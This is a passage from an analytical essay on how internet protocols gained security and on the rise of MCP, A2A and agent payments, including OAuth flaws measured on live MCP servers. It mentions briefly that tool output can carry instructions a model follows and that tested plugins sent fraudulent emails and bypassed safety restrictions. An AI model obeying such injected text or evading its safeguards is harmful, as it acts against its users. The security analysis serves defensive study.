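The work of switching to IPv6 fell on its early users. The new protocol is incompatible with the old one, so they had to run both to reach everyone else. An easier alternative was the network address translator, a device that lets many computers share one address under the old protocol. Thaler and Aboba explain that anyone could install a translator without coordinating with anyone else, even their internet provider, and benefit immediately. Translators presumably made the switch to IPv6 much less urgent, but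 they also caused problems for some applications.

### What finally moved HTTPS

HTTPS is the only one of the four with a clear turning point. Netscape developed the encryption layer in the 1990s to protect web traffic, and the IETF later took it over as Transport Layer Security (TLS). But for years, website owners used HTTPS mainly for payments, where the card industry required it.

To use HTTPS, a website needs a certificate, a signed statement that links its domain name to a cryptographic key. Owners had to buy and install one, and studies found the process too complicated even for people who knew the field well. A site that stayed with HTTP lost almost nothing directly, because eavesdropping harmed its visitors, who often could not tell that it had happened.

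Bucknall and colleagues credit three changes with breaking this pattern. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit certificate authority, began issuing free certificates through software that automatically checks whether the applicant controls the domain, which removed most of the practical obstacle. Browser makers began to warn users about unencrypted sites, so owners who didn't adopt HTTPS risked deterring visitors. The US government required all federal websites to support HTTPS by the end of 2016.

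These changes overlapped, and no one can say with confidence how much each contributed. Half of the popular sites still used HTTP by default in 2017, after the federal deadline had passed, so the mandate alone had not moved the wider web to HTTPS. It applied to a limited group of sites, as the earlier rules on card payments had. The free certificates probably made the browser warnings easier to justify, since the owner of a small site could now respond to a warning without paying.

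Unlike DNSSEC, HTTPS also protected a site's visitors as soon as the site switched, whatever other sites did, because browsers already supported it. The same three measures might do less for a protocol that needs many independent parties to act together. They also require a finished secure option to adopt, which Bucknall and colleagues say is still missing for many security features of agent protocols.

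### Where security ranks among the causes of success

Thaler and Aboba call a protocol successful if it meets its original goals and is widely used. A "wildly successful" protocol, such as HTTP, goes far beyond the purpose or scale its designers intended. In their eight case studies, the most important causes of initial success were meeting a real need and benefiting early adopters before everyone else had joined; good technical design had little effect. Where rivals were equal on the first two, open specifications and free code often decided the result.

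Security is one of the three factors listed for wild success, along with extensibility and the absence of a hard limit on growth, but it is not among the causes listed for initial success. Attackers tend to ignore a protocol until it has enough users to be a worthwhile target, so security weaknesses do little to slow early adoption.

The early web fits this account. HTTP 1.0 could send passwords as readable text, and the web at first did not protect credit card numbers, but it offered forms and other features that its rivals lacked. RADIUS and TACACS+, two protocols for checking network users' credentials, are a closer comparison because both met the same need. RADIUS had no support for confidentiality, while TACACS+ could encrypt its messages, but RADIUS won because its specification and code were open from early on.

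SSH, a protocol for logging in to a distant computer securely, is a more encouraging example. One rival required an organisation to run a special key server, and another required shared keys or an infrastructure for issuing them. With SSH, users accepted an unknown key the first time they connected, and the software stored it for later connections. Experts criticised this as a leap of faith, since an attacker might be present at that first connection, but users liked it and SSH became the clear winner. So people did want security, as long as they could have it without a large installation. The first version had serious weaknesses, and its designers corrected some of them in the second.

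Thaler and Aboba conclude that a protocol can survive security flaws if people can extend it. The combination of flaws and limited extensibility "tends to be deadly", and they cite early online games that failed because their makers could not stop cheating. This suggests that companies will not reliably choose the safest agent protocol at first, so the people who write the specification would have to include safety, or at least leave room to add it later.

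### Flexibility that stopped working

TLS appeared able to accommodate new versions. When a browser connects, it sends the server the number of the newest version it supports, and the server should choose the newest version that both support. If a browser offers TLS 1.3 to a server that supports only TLS 1.2, the server should choose 1.2.

*Why TLS 1.3 isn't in browsers yet*, a late 2017 account by Sullivan, an engineer at the web infrastructure company Cloudflare, traces the problem back to TLS 1.2, the previous version. Some servers cut the connection when a browser offered TLS 1.2. To keep those sites working, browser makers programmed their browsers to retry with older and older versions, down to SSL 3.0. An attacker on the network could fake the failures and force a modern browser and server to use the old protocol. In October 2014 researchers published POODLE, an attack that could reveal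 information encrypted with SSL 3.0. The workaround for old servers had exposed people whose own software was up to date. Firefox dropped the workaround in 2015 and Chrome in 2016.

The same fault then blocked TLS 1.3. In many measurements, more than 3% of servers disconnected when they received the new version number. David Benjamin, one of the engineers involved, proposed that the browser's first message should give TLS 1.2 as its version and use an extension to list the versions the browser supported. Most servers accepted this, but when Firefox and Chrome tried TLS 1.3 with some users in February 2017, a surprising number of connections still failed.

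The cause was middleboxes, equipment between the browser and the server that companies and mobile networks use to inspect or filter traffic. Their makers had tested them against the traffic they saw. Some fields had been in every message for twenty years, so the equipment relied on them and broke connections that lacked them. In *Update on TLS 1.3 Middlebox Issues*, Rescorla (2017) reported added failure rates that were minimal at Facebook, about 1.5% for Firefox and about 3.4% for Chrome. The three companies used different methods and groups of users.

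Rescorla presented a choice between falling back to TLS 1.2 again and changing TLS 1.3 to suit the middleboxes. The designers changed TLS 1.3. They put back a session identifier and an extra message that no longer had any function, so that the start of a connection looked like TLS 1.2. The cryptography stayed the same. Sullivan gives these shares of successful connections:

| Test | TLS 1.2 | TLS 1.3 |
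|---|---|---|
| Firefox to Cloudflare, before the disguise | 97.8% | 96.1% |
| Chrome to Gmail, before the disguise | 98.3% | 92.3% |
| Firefox, with the disguise | 98.42% | 98.37% |
| Chrome, with the disguise | 98.6% | 98.8% |

Once TLS 1.3 had been changed to look like TLS 1.2 on the network, Chrome and Firefox turned it on by default. Its share of Cloudflare's connections rose from 0.06% in December 2017 to between 5% and 6% in May 2018. Facebook had far fewer people to persuade because it ran both its own apps and its own servers. By August 2018, it reported that more than half of its internet traffic used TLS 1.3.

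*The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026), revised in July 2026, keeps the old version number and a section on compatibility with middleboxes, so the protocol is still disguised as an earlier version.

Engineers call this loss of flexibility ossification. A specification may allow a field to change, but if it never does, some programmers will write software that depends on it staying the same. That software works until someone changes the field, and by then it is widely used. Adam Langley, another engineer who worked on TLS, compared the effect to a hinge that rusts because nobody opens the door.

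Benjamin (2020), in *Applying Generate Random Extensions And Sustain Extensibility (GREASE) to TLS Extensibility*, set out a way to keep TLS extensible. The specification reserves certain values that will never have a meaning, and browsers include some of them at random when they connect. Servers are supposed to ignore these values, and one that doesn't will fail at once, while its developers can still fix it easily. The reserved values are spread out so that programmers will find it easier to ignore every unknown value than to recognise these.

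*Long-Term Viability of Protocol Extension Mechanisms* (Thomson and Pauly, 2021) warns that the technique is limited because meaningless values exercise only a small part of what a real extension would need. It recommends that a protocol depend on its extension mechanism for everyday work. Email software, for instance, must handle header fields to deliver any message, and it receives unfamiliar ones so often that developers rarely have trouble adding more. Clear rules for handling failures also help. The first version of SNMP, a protocol for managing network equipment, required programs to discard any message with the wrong version number. Programs followed this rule, and later versions spread without the trouble that TLS had.

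A protocol can still be repaired after it ossifies, but the repair can be difficult and disruptive. The Domain Name System had a mechanism for adding features, but some servers failed when they received it, and resolver operators worked around those servers by switching it off. On a flag day in 2019, the operators and software makers removed the workaround together. Thomson and Pauly report that this took an enormous coordinated effort, and that afterwards most clients could no longer reach a small number of servers and the names they served.

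An optional approval field in an agent protocol could become unusable in the same way if no client sent it for several years. But tolerating unknown fields is not enough for safety. A server can safely ignore an unfamiliar email header, but if it ignores a field that requires the owner's approval, it will carry out the order without waiting. Designers need a way to mark such a field so that a server must either support it or refuse the request, and clients need to use that mark from the beginning.

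### How far the lesson carries

HTTP, DNS and the internet's routing protocol attract attention because they survived. Their missing security looks like a costly mistake because people were still using them decades later and had to pay for repairs. A protocol that had strong security from the start but found no users would need no repairs, and few people would study it. Thaler and Aboba include two failures, but neither seems to have failed because of too much or too little security. WAP, an early protocol for bringing the web to mobile phones, carried patent royalties, and a say in its maintenance cost $27,000. Multicast between networks, a method of sending one stream to many receivers, required changes to every router along the way. Two failures are also a small sample, and Thaler and Aboba chose their cases to support their conclusions.

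There is some evidence that heavier security would have prevented adoption. SSH beat protocols with similar benefits because it was easier to install. If HTTP had required a certificate from the start, every owner of an early website would have had to buy one and complete a set-up procedure that skilled people were still failing to complete twenty years later. Many might have chosen another system or stayed offline. This objection applies to security that early adopters have to buy or set up, but it is much weaker against a version number, a reserved field or a rule on how to reject unknown messages, which all take little work to include.

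Security features that are standardized early can also be flawed. WEP, the original protection for Wi-Fi networks, was part of the standard and spread widely because it was the only option, but its designers had used a cipher incorrectly. WEP itself couldn't be improved, but the wider Wi-Fi standard allowed engineers to replace it with something better. An approval field designed for an agent protocol today might need replacing too, so its designers would also have to plan for a replacement.

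Bucknall and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison is imperfect. The internet developed over decades with public money, while companies have built agent protocols in months. Researchers counted more than 70,000 potential MCP servers in February 2026, about 15 months after the protocol's release. The internet took roughly two decades to reach a similar number of connected computers. These counts measure quite different things, since an MCP server is a program that one developer may have written in an afternoon, but the difference in speed is still large.

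Bucknall and colleagues infer from this that the internet's difficulties are a lower bound on what agent protocols could face. Their evidence does not support so strong a claim. Rapid growth leaves less time to correct a design before many systems depend on it. But young software may still have developers maintaining it, and a few large companies supply many of the clients. Facebook's experience with TLS 1.3 suggests that such companies can change quickly when they want to. Bucknall and colleagues do not claim to have measured a security deficit in MCP, and they call for studies that would measure one.

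Public funding let a closed academic community put off security, since nobody was yet selling anything over the network. But it also paid for the free code that helped TCP/IP win, and it gave one government department enough authority over the ARPANET to make everyone switch to it on the same day. No one has that authority over the companies and individuals who run MCP servers.

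## From competing tool interfaces to one default, 2023 to 2025

MCP spread without anyone in that position, and it followed at least one earlier attempt at a common interface. OpenAI opened ChatGPT to outside tools in March 2023, twenty months before Anthropic released MCP, and closed that interface about a year later.

### Plugins and function calling

A ChatGPT plugin connected the chatbot to another company's service. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), the developer needed an API (a set of addresses where other programs can send requests) and a description of it in OpenAPI, an existing format for describing APIs. The developer then wrote a short manifest file containing the plugin's name, one description for people and another for the model, and the type of login the service required. Users picked their plugins at the start of a conversation, and ChatGPT added each plugin's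 documentation to the model's input so the model could generate calls to the service.

The first twelve outside developers of ChatGPT plugins included Expedia, Instacart and Slack. OpenAI wrote that it expected open standards to emerge for plugin interfaces and was working on an early attempt at one. Its testers had found that plugins without safeguards could send fraudulent emails and bypass safety restrictions. OpenAI limited its own browsing plugin to requests that fetch pages, which kept the model from submitting forms. Because OpenAI controlled which plugins ChatGPT could use, it could impose new limits on all of them at once.

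OpenAI could also end the plugin format on its own. A notice on its developer forum, *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, told users that they could not install plugins or start new conversations with them after 19 March 2024, and that existing conversations would stop on 9 April. Developers had made more than a thousand plugins by then. Zapier, which sells software that connects online services, retired its plugin on OpenAI's timetable. Gizmodo reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in an interview that plugins lacked "product market fit", meaning that too few people wanted them. OpenAI later asked the interview's publisher to take it down.

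OpenAI added function calling in June 2023 for developers building their own applications. The developer describes each available function to the model in JSON Schema, a format for stating which fields data must have. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) uses the question "What's the weather like in Boston?" as an example. The model replies with the name `get_current_weather` and the argument `Boston`, and the developer's program runs the function. OpenAI had trained two of its models to recognise when a question needed a function and to produce arguments in the right structure.

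The same announcement warned that text returned by a tool could contain instructions that the model would follow. It advised developers to use only trusted tools and to have their applications ask the user for confirmation before sending an email, posting online or buying something. Each developer had to decide whether to follow this advice and how to build the confirmation step.

Function calling outlasted plugins. Anthropic and Google built their own versions, with slightly different formats. For example, developers describe a function's inputs in a field named `parameters` in OpenAI's format and `input_schema` in Anthropic's. Toolkits for building AI applications, such as LangChain, also had their own wrappers, so a connector written for one toolkit usually needed changes to work in another.

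A programmer can convert `parameters` to `input_schema` in a few lines. Function calling covers how a model requests a tool, but developers had the larger job of writing separate code for each service to find the tool, connect to it, log in, and detect when its inputs changed.

### Counting connectors

When Anthropic announced MCP on 25 November 2024, it said the protocol was needed because every new data source required its own custom implementation. For 10 applications and 100 tools, a shared protocol replaces 1,000 separate connectors with 110 programs (10 clients and 100 servers). Adding an eleventh application then takes one more client instead of 100 more connectors.

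The calculation assumes that every application uses every tool, which is rarely true. If each of the ten applications used only 11 of the tools, they would also need 110 separate connectors, and the protocol would save nothing at first. The saving grows with the number of tools each application uses. It also depends on who does the work, because without a protocol the makers of AI applications write most of the connectors, while MCP lets the owner of a service, or any other programmer, write one server for all of them.

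### MCP as Anthropic released it

The first working version ran on a user's own computer. On the day of the launch, Willison (2024) described in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* how users could configure Claude Desktop, Anthropic's application for Mac and Windows, to start servers and exchange messages with them. Besides tools, a server could offer resources (content the application can add to the model's input) and prompts (templates with blanks to fill in). The restaurant's server might offer `search_inventory` as a tool, the current supplier list as a resource, and a weekly order template as a prompt.

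The messages followed JSON-RPC, the same general convention as in the basil search. Model Context Protocol's *Base Protocol* allowed three types of message. A request had to carry an identifier and the name of an operation, a response had to carry the identifier of its request, and a notification had no identifier because it needed no reply.

A session began with the client and server exchanging the protocol versions and optional features they supported. The client then asked for the list of tools, and the restaurant's server would have replied with something like this:

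```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "result": {
    "tools": [{
      "name": "search_inventory",
      "description": "Look up an ingredient and return the stock in kilos",
      "inputSchema": {
        "type": "object",
        "properties": { "query": { "type": "string" } },
        "required": ["query"]
      }
    }]
  }
}
```

The application passed these descriptions to the model in the function-calling format that the model's maker used. When the model produced a call to `search_inventory`, the client turned it into a `tools/call` request. MCP therefore kept function calling in place and standardised the connection to the tools, which developers had been writing by hand.

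Model Context Protocol's *Transports* (2024) defined two ways to carry the messages. In the local method, stdio, the client started the server as a program on the same machine, and the two exchanged lines of text. The remote method used HTTP with Server-Sent Events (SSE), which lets a web server send messages over an open connection. The specification recommended that clients support stdio whenever possible.

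MCP's first release had no authorisation framework and no way for a server to mark a tool as read-only or destructive. The maintainers added both in the next revision, dated 26 March 2025 (Model Context Protocol, 2025). For its first four months, MCP therefore lacked a standard place to state what login a service required, which the abandoned plugin format had included in its manifest from the start.

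The omission was less serious for a local server, which runs on the user's machine and can read a password or key stored there. A remote server needs a way to identify the caller. The first release also had no field for recording a person's approval, although OpenAI had recommended confirmation steps seventeen months earlier. OpenAI's advice is good evidence that companies knew an agent should ask before buying something, but much weaker evidence that they knew an investigator would later need proof of the answer.

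### Who adopted it, and when

Individual programmers were the first to adopt MCP. Ten days after MCP's release, someone published an unofficial server for Google Calendar, months before Anthropic and OpenAI added calendar tools to their chatbots. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* dates the start of MCP's growth into a busy market of tool servers to January 2025. Zapier, which had lost its ChatGPT plugin in 2024, eventually listed 30,000 tools across 7,000 services.

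OpenAI announced in March 2025 that it would support MCP across its products. The press report that Bucknall and colleagues cite for this is dated 26 March, the same day as the MCP revision that added authorisation. Programmers who adopted MCP before then did so without authorisation rules, but we can't tell from the dates whether OpenAI would have done the same. Google said in April that its Gemini models would support MCP, and in May Microsoft announced support across its main products, including Windows. In December Anthropic handed the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it had set up with OpenAI, Google and others.

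### What Stein counted

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) gives the most detailed figures on MCP's spread. Stein, who works at the UK government's AI Security Institute, searched the code-hosting site GitHub for projects that mentioned "mcp server" and that at least one user had starred. He added entries from Smithery, a registry of MCP servers, and checked the collection against two public lists. This produced 73,338 potential servers. He then removed duplicates and unstarred projects, and used a language model to remove entries that were only documentation or unrelated code. This left 19,388 servers, about a quarter of the initial collection, offering 177,436 tools.

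Bucknall and colleagues therefore use the count before checking, more than 70,000 servers, in their comparison with the early internet. A fairer comparison would use 19,388, though this leaves out every server that a company built for its own staff and never published.

To see whether people used the published servers, Stein looked for download records on npm and PyPI, two registries from which programmers install packages, and found them for 3,854 of the servers. The UK AI Security Institute's summary of the study, *How are AI Agents used?*, reports that monthly downloads grew from 80,000 to 14 million. Official servers, which companies such as PayPal and Stripe publish for their own services, accounted for 45 million of the 78 million downloads over the whole period but only about 5% of the tools.

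Stein also sorted the tools by what they let an agent do. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, such as by editing a file or sending an email. Action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. A language model sorted the tools, and fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning checked 100 tools each. They agreed with its labels 81% of the time. The model also labelled software and IT tools as 67% of all tools and 90% of downloads, but labels for field of work are less reliable because the checkers often disagreed with one another about them.

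The shift towards action matters for safety because a tool that deletes files does damage immediately, while a wrong answer from a search tool does none until someone acts on it. But the download figures mostly reflect developers trying things out. They exclude remote servers, copies that companies store internally, and the ready-made connections that ordinary users switch on in a chatbot. Stein compared the download figures with usage counts from Smithery, which include some remote servers, and found that IT tools made up about 80% of use there. The download figures do seem biased towards developers, but not enough to reverse the result.

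In an earlier count, *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025) gathered 17,630 entries from six online catalogues over 14 days and also judged fewer than half to be valid. The rest included placeholders, abandoned copies and projects with no working code. Their filter was probably still too generous. They report that 21.9% of the valid servers had been inactive for more than a year, but MCP was only ten months old when the study appeared, so those projects must have started as something else or never have been MCP servers at all.

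### Reconciling the download figures

Supporters of MCP most often quote download counts for its software development kits (SDKs), the packages programmers use to build clients and servers. Around the turn of 2026, the usual figure was 97 million downloads a month for the Python and TypeScript kits. Digital Applied's *MCP Dev Summit 2026 Readout* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells AI services, gives 110 million, from a conference talk in April. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) says that monthly downloads had recently passed 400 million, four times the level at the start of the year. The protocol's own announcement, published the same day, puts the figure at close to half a billion.

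| Date | Downloads a month | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Around the turn of 2026 | 97 million | Two kits, Python and TypeScript |
| February 2026 | 14 million | Server packages that Stein could match to download records |
| April 2026 | 110 million | Kits, as Digital Applied reports them |
| July 2026 | Over 400 million | Kits, as Anthropic reports them |
| July 2026 | Close to 500 million | Four kits: TypeScript, Python, Go and C# |

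The figures are compatible. Quadrupling 97 million gives 388 million, close to Anthropic's figure, and the two July numbers could differ because of rounding, the month chosen or the kits included. If the April figure is right, downloads rose by about 13% in the first few months of the year and then roughly quadrupled by the end of July. The number of people building with MCP is unlikely to have grown that quickly. The jump could have come from a popular package starting to include one of the kits, or from coding agents setting up a fresh machine for every job, but neither Anthropic nor the maintainers give a cause.

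The server packages have a much lower total partly because Stein could match only a fifth of the servers. The kits also get downloaded along with other software. A company that has one MCP server on a test machine and rebuilds the machine 200 times a day may download a kit 6,000 times a month. A popular remote server, however many people use it, downloads the kit only when its owner installs or rebuilds it.

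Downloads also don't show how many tool calls agents make or which version of the protocol their programs follow. The maintainers would need to know the version before making a safety feature compulsory. Better evidence of use is scarce and mostly comes from companies with an interest in the protocol. In the July announcement from Model Context Protocol, a director at Honeycomb, which sells system-monitoring software, says agents now make nearly 20% of the interactive queries on its service. Anthropic says millions of people a day use the servers in Claude's directory, which lists a little over 950.

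### Agents that call other agents

Protocols for communication between agents developed differently. IBM released the Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) in March 2025, and Google released A2A in April. The two did the same job, so a restaurant and a supplier that had chosen different protocols would have needed a converter. In June Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit organisation that hosts open-source projects. In August IBM's team merged ACP into A2A.

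Neither protocol had much of an installed base, which probably made the merger easier. This fits Katz and Shapiro's finding that firms with small networks tend to want compatibility. Google had also designed A2A with input from Salesforce, SAP, ServiceNow and Workday, whose business software many companies already used, so IBM would have been at a disadvantage in competing for their support.

Use of A2A has been slower to follow. In TechTarget's July 2026 article *All agentic AI data access, orchestration hinges on these two standards*, a partner at the consultancy Emerton Data says the firm uses MCP heavily but A2A very little so far, because its clients are still automating one process at a time. That is only one consultancy, but an executive at the software company Digital.ai says much the same about large businesses in general. He adds that A2A still lacks a common way for an agent to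 prove its identity to agents from other vendors, a gap that working groups are trying to close. If a planning agent delegates to a testing agent that then changes a live system, the system's owner has to trust a chain of programs it cannot check.

So companies agreed on A2A before many of them needed it. Its maintainers can add identity checks while relatively few programs depend on it, but they have also seen fewer real failures that could guide the design.

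### Why developers chose MCP

Network effects explain how MCP kept its lead better than how it gained one. In December 2024 MCP had one main client, so a developer who wrote a server gained little from other people adopting the protocol. But that developer could write a server for a calendar and have Claude read the calendar the same day. Thaler and Aboba found that a benefit that doesn't depend on other adopters is one of the two most important causes of initial success in internet protocols.

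The support of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft then gave developers good reason to expect MCP to last. A company could write one server that worked with several competing chatbots, which no plugin had offered. Gary Lerhaupt of Salesforce told TechTarget he was amazed at how quickly the industry had aligned on MCP and A2A when it could have produced "15 variants". The growth in tools roughly fits this account. According to the UK AI Security Institute, public MCP tools rose from around 5,000 to 177,000 in about a year, so nearly all of them appeared after the large companies began to join.

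That growth may also have happened because servers became much easier to write in the same period. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6% of new servers in January 2025 and in 62% by February 2026, and his method detects only assistance that leaves a visible label. Some of the increase after March 2025 would probably have happened even if OpenAI had not adopted the protocol.

Plugins and A2A also suggest that large companies' support is not enough. ChatGPT was already popular when OpenAI launched plugins, but the plugins still failed. Many large companies backed A2A, but a year later at least one heavy user of MCP had found little use for A2A. MCP had large companies' support and was also immediately useful.

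Open code probably helped OpenAI adopt a rival's protocol, because OpenAI did not have to depend on Anthropic for permission or software, but it does not explain why MCP did better than other open protocols. Timing may also have helped, since developers had seventeen months of experience with function calling before MCP came out, and the large companies had not yet settled on incompatible alternatives. This resembles the dip between Clark's two elephants, although such a dip is easy to find once the winner is known.

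Simplicity is the factor that affects safety most directly. In 2023 a plugin developer had to get off OpenAI's waiting list and run a service that ChatGPT could reach over the internet. An early MCP server could be a small program on the developer's laptop, with no web address and no login. Early MCP was simple partly because it had no authorisation, and the maintainers reported in July 2026 that developers spend most of their integration time on authorisation. Requiring it in the first release might have driven some of them away.

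But the maintainers could have required authorisation only for remote servers, which would have left local ones just as easy to write. Early adoption might have suffered very little. The extra work would have delayed Anthropic's release, and nobody can say whether a competitor would have taken advantage of that.

### Whether MCP is a dominant design

MCP is still too young for Anderson and Tushman's four-year test, and the evidence that it accounts for more than half of new installations is incomplete. Stein collected only MCP servers, so his data can't be used to calculate MCP's share of all the tools agents use. Agents also use tools that model makers build into their products, connectors that developers write with function calling, and terminal commands. A proper test would count new agent installations of every kind and measure the share that use MCP.

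MCP is a standard among agent developers in the looser sense that most of them treat it as normal. Stein notes that every agent-related project among GitHub's ten most popular new projects in the first half of 2025 either built MCP infrastructure or supported the protocol. The UK AI Security Institute calls it the dominant open standard for connecting agents to tools. Most large vendors support it, and no other open protocol for this purpose has comparable backing.

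Developers settled on MCP while its design was still changing. In Abernathy and Utterback's sequence, large changes to a product become rare once a dominant design emerges. But MCP's maintainers replaced the remote transport in March 2025, four months after the first release, and removed sessions in July 2026.

The old transport remained in use after the maintainers replaced it. Six months after the change, Guo and colleagues classified 194 of 341 clients as using SSE and took this as a sign that SSE was becoming the de facto standard. More likely, many developers had not updated their clients. The new transport can also use SSE to stream replies, so the researchers may have counted some updated clients with the old ones. If most of the 194 were out of date, much of the protocol's installed base already lagged behind its specification, even though the protocol was young.

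### Payments, where several protocols still compete

Agreement on how agents reach tools has not spread to every related problem. In *The protocol proliferation problem*, Branscombe (2026) lists separate proposals for finding services, identifying agents and carrying their traffic. Three unrelated protocols have used the initials ACP: one from IBM, one that connects coding agents to code editors, and the Agentic Commerce Protocol from OpenAI and Stripe. David Mooter, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, described the situation to her as a "land grab".

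Payments are one unsettled area, and the competitors there are already powerful. Petrova and colleagues count Visa, Mastercard and Stripe among the companies with agent payment protocols. Visa and Mastercard each have a large network of cardholders and shops, and in Katz and Shapiro's model, firms with large networks tend to resist compatibility. A rival AI company gave up little by adopting MCP, since Anthropic did not charge for its use, but a payment company that adopts a competitor's protocol may lose influence over transactions that earn it fees.

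Agents already have tools for making payments, though no payment protocol has become the standard. The UK AI Security Institute found that the number of MCP servers able to make payments grew from 46 in January 2025 to more than 1,200 a year later. Many of them handle cryptocurrency, and a mistaken cryptocurrency transfer may be impossible to reverse. MCP treats a payment like any other tool call and has no standard field to show a bank that the account's owner agreed to it.

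Payment companies have a stronger reason than most to create that field. When a customer disputes a purchase, the shop, the bank or the card network bears the loss, and each will want proof of who approved the purchase. Because human approval is part of the product in payments, it may enter the protocols early without pressure from regulators. But if several protocols survive, a shop may receive approvals in several formats, and an agent that pays with two different cards will leave two kinds of record.

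## Authorisation and consent added after release, 2025 to 2026

MCP's maintainers added authorisation rules in March 2025 and revised them three times over the next sixteen months. This history shows how quickly a young agent protocol can gain a safety property it lacked at release, and how far the software already in use keeps up.

### How an unknown client gets permission

MCP's authorisation rules build on OAuth. If the restaurant's manager connects `kitchen-manager` to a remote inventory server, the process runs roughly like this:

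1. The client sends a request without a token. The server refuses it, and the client looks up the authorisation server that issues tokens for it.
2. The client opens the manager's browser at the authorisation server and passes along its own client ID and a return address.
3. The manager logs in, sees a consent page that names the client, and approves.
4. The authorisation server sends the browser to the return address with a short-lived code.
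5. The client exchanges the code for an access token, which it sends with every later request.

Anyone who can exchange the code gets the token, so the code needs protection. Under a scheme called PKCE, the client generates a random secret, sends a hash of it in step 2 and reveals the secret in step 5. A thief who copies the code on its way back can't exchange it without the secret. The March 2025 revision required every client to use PKCE.

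Step 2 assumes that the client already has an ID. On the ordinary web, a developer gets one by registering an application by hand with each company. According to the March 2025 text of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), clients cannot know in advance which servers people will want to use, and manual registration would create friction. The text therefore recommended Dynamic Client Registration (DCR), in which the client sends the authorisation server its details, including its return address, and immediately receives an ID with no person involved. The authorisation server usually has no way to check that a program calling itself `kitchen-manager` is the real one.

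These rules applied only to developers who chose to implement authorisation over HTTP. Local servers were supposed to take their credentials from settings on the user's machine. Stack Overflow (2026) explains that the client and a local server do not explicitly authenticate each other.

### Three rounds of repair

The first gap was that a malicious service could take a token it received and use it at another service that trusted the same authorisation server. Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening* describes the change of June 2025, which made clients request each token for one specific server. The server must reject tokens meant for any other. Model Context Protocol (2026) states that tokens are tied to a specific server only if the authorisation server supports this.

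In November 2025 the maintainers recommended a different way to identify clients, the Client ID Metadata Document. The client's maker publishes a short file on its own website, and the file's address serves as the client ID. A minimal one for the restaurant's client would look like this:

```json
{
  "client_id": "https://kitchen.example.com/oauth/client.json",
  "client_name": "Kitchen Manager",
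  "redirect_uris": ["http://127.0.0.1:3000/callback"]
}
```

According to Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026), the authorisation server fetches the file and checks that `client_id` matches the file's address and that the return address in the request is on the list. It then shows the client's name on the consent page. An attacker who uses this ID cannot add a return address without controlling `kitchen.example.com`. Model Context Protocol's proposal for the change describes trust as coming from the client's domain.

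An attacker can still publish a file on another domain and put "Kitchen Manager" in it, so the manager needs to see the domain as well as the name. The return address above also points to the user's own computer, where a different program might be listening. The method adds a risk that DCR did not have, because the authorisation server fetches an address that a stranger supplies. Model Context Protocol (2025) warns that a malicious client could use this to make the server contact private systems.

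The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) addressed confusion between authorisation servers. An MCP client may be registered with a dozen authorisation servers, some discovered only minutes earlier, and a malicious one can try to make the client attribute a response to the wrong server. The client must now record which server it started with and, if the response names its issuer, compare the issuer with that record before exchanging the authorisation code. Authorisation servers SHOULD name the issuer but are not required to, and the comparison rule does not cover responses that omit it. The protocol also forbids clients from reusing stored credentials with a different authorisation server.

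| Revision | How an unknown client gets an ID | Other protection added |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | No rule | None |
| March 2025 | DCR recommended | OAuth 2.1, with PKCE for all clients |
| June 2025 | DCR still recommended | Tokens for one named server |
| November 2025 | Metadata documents recommended, DCR optional | Clients must refuse authorisation servers that don't advertise PKCE |
| July 2026 | DCR deprecated but still allowed | Issuer checks; stored credentials tied to their issuer |

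MCP's new policy requires at least twelve months between deprecating a feature and removing it. In the meantime, the maintainers are still repairing DCR. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that the July revision requires clients to state at registration whether they are web or native applications, so that the authorisation server can apply suitable checks.

### What researchers found on live servers

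In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested live servers. They collected 28,715 candidate addresses from two search engines for internet-connected machines, sent each an MCP greeting, and kept the 7,973 that answered properly.

Of these, 3,233 (41%) let anyone use their tools without logging in. Another 2,312 used a fixed key or token, and 2,428 used OAuth. Most of the open servers the researchers examined were tests or demonstrations, but one gave access to more than 5,000 internal business records, including customers' names, phone numbers and addresses.

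The OAuth tests covered far fewer servers, 119 in all. Manual registration would have taken too much work, so the researchers started with the 1,118 servers that advertised DCR. They removed duplicates, servers that failed or needed no login, and 316 that companies had restricted to their own users. They connected to each remaining server with an ordinary client, used a program to inspect and alter the login traffic, and confirmed every reported flaw by hand. They used their own accounts and did not take over anyone else's.

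| Flaw | Servers affected, of 119 |
|---|---|
| Registration accepts any return address from an unknown client | 114 |
| Login works with PKCE missing or weakened | 81 |
| Consent page does not show the return address | 72 |
| Login accepts a return address that the client did not register | 28 |
| Login accepts a client ID that nobody registered | 12 |

The study's 96.6% figure refers to the 115 servers that accepted either any return address at registration or an unregistered client ID. Open registration is dangerous because an attacker can register their own client and, if they persuade the manager to approve it, receive the code in step 4. PKCE does not prevent this, because the attacker started the process and holds the secret.

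The flaw appeared in 115 of the 119 MCP servers tested (96.6%), but the researchers selected those servers because they offered DCR, so the rate can't be applied to MCP servers in general. The result doesn't cover the 1,310 OAuth servers that did not advertise DCR, and servers behind company access controls may well be more secure. The study also excluded local servers and those on private networks. The 115 servers are less than 5% of the OAuth servers found, but that isn't an estimate of the true rate because nobody tested the rest.

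It is also debatable whether the people who run these servers are at fault for open registration. DCR exists so that unknown clients can register, and the specification recommended it for eight months. A server can restrict the return addresses it accepts, but developers who followed the recommendation could easily end up with the flaw. The 28 servers that accepted an unregistered return address during login, however, broke the specification, which already required an exact check. Stricter wording might reduce open registration, but it would do little to make developers follow rules they already ignore.

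Weak OAuth was common before MCP. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier test by Philippaerts, Preuveneers and Joosen (2022), in which 97 of 100 OAuth providers had left at least one threat unaddressed. Attempts to weaken PKCE succeeded against 43% of the providers that supported it, compared with 68% of the MCP servers. The samples are too different for a precise comparison, but the problem seems somewhat worse in MCP.

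### The dispute over local servers

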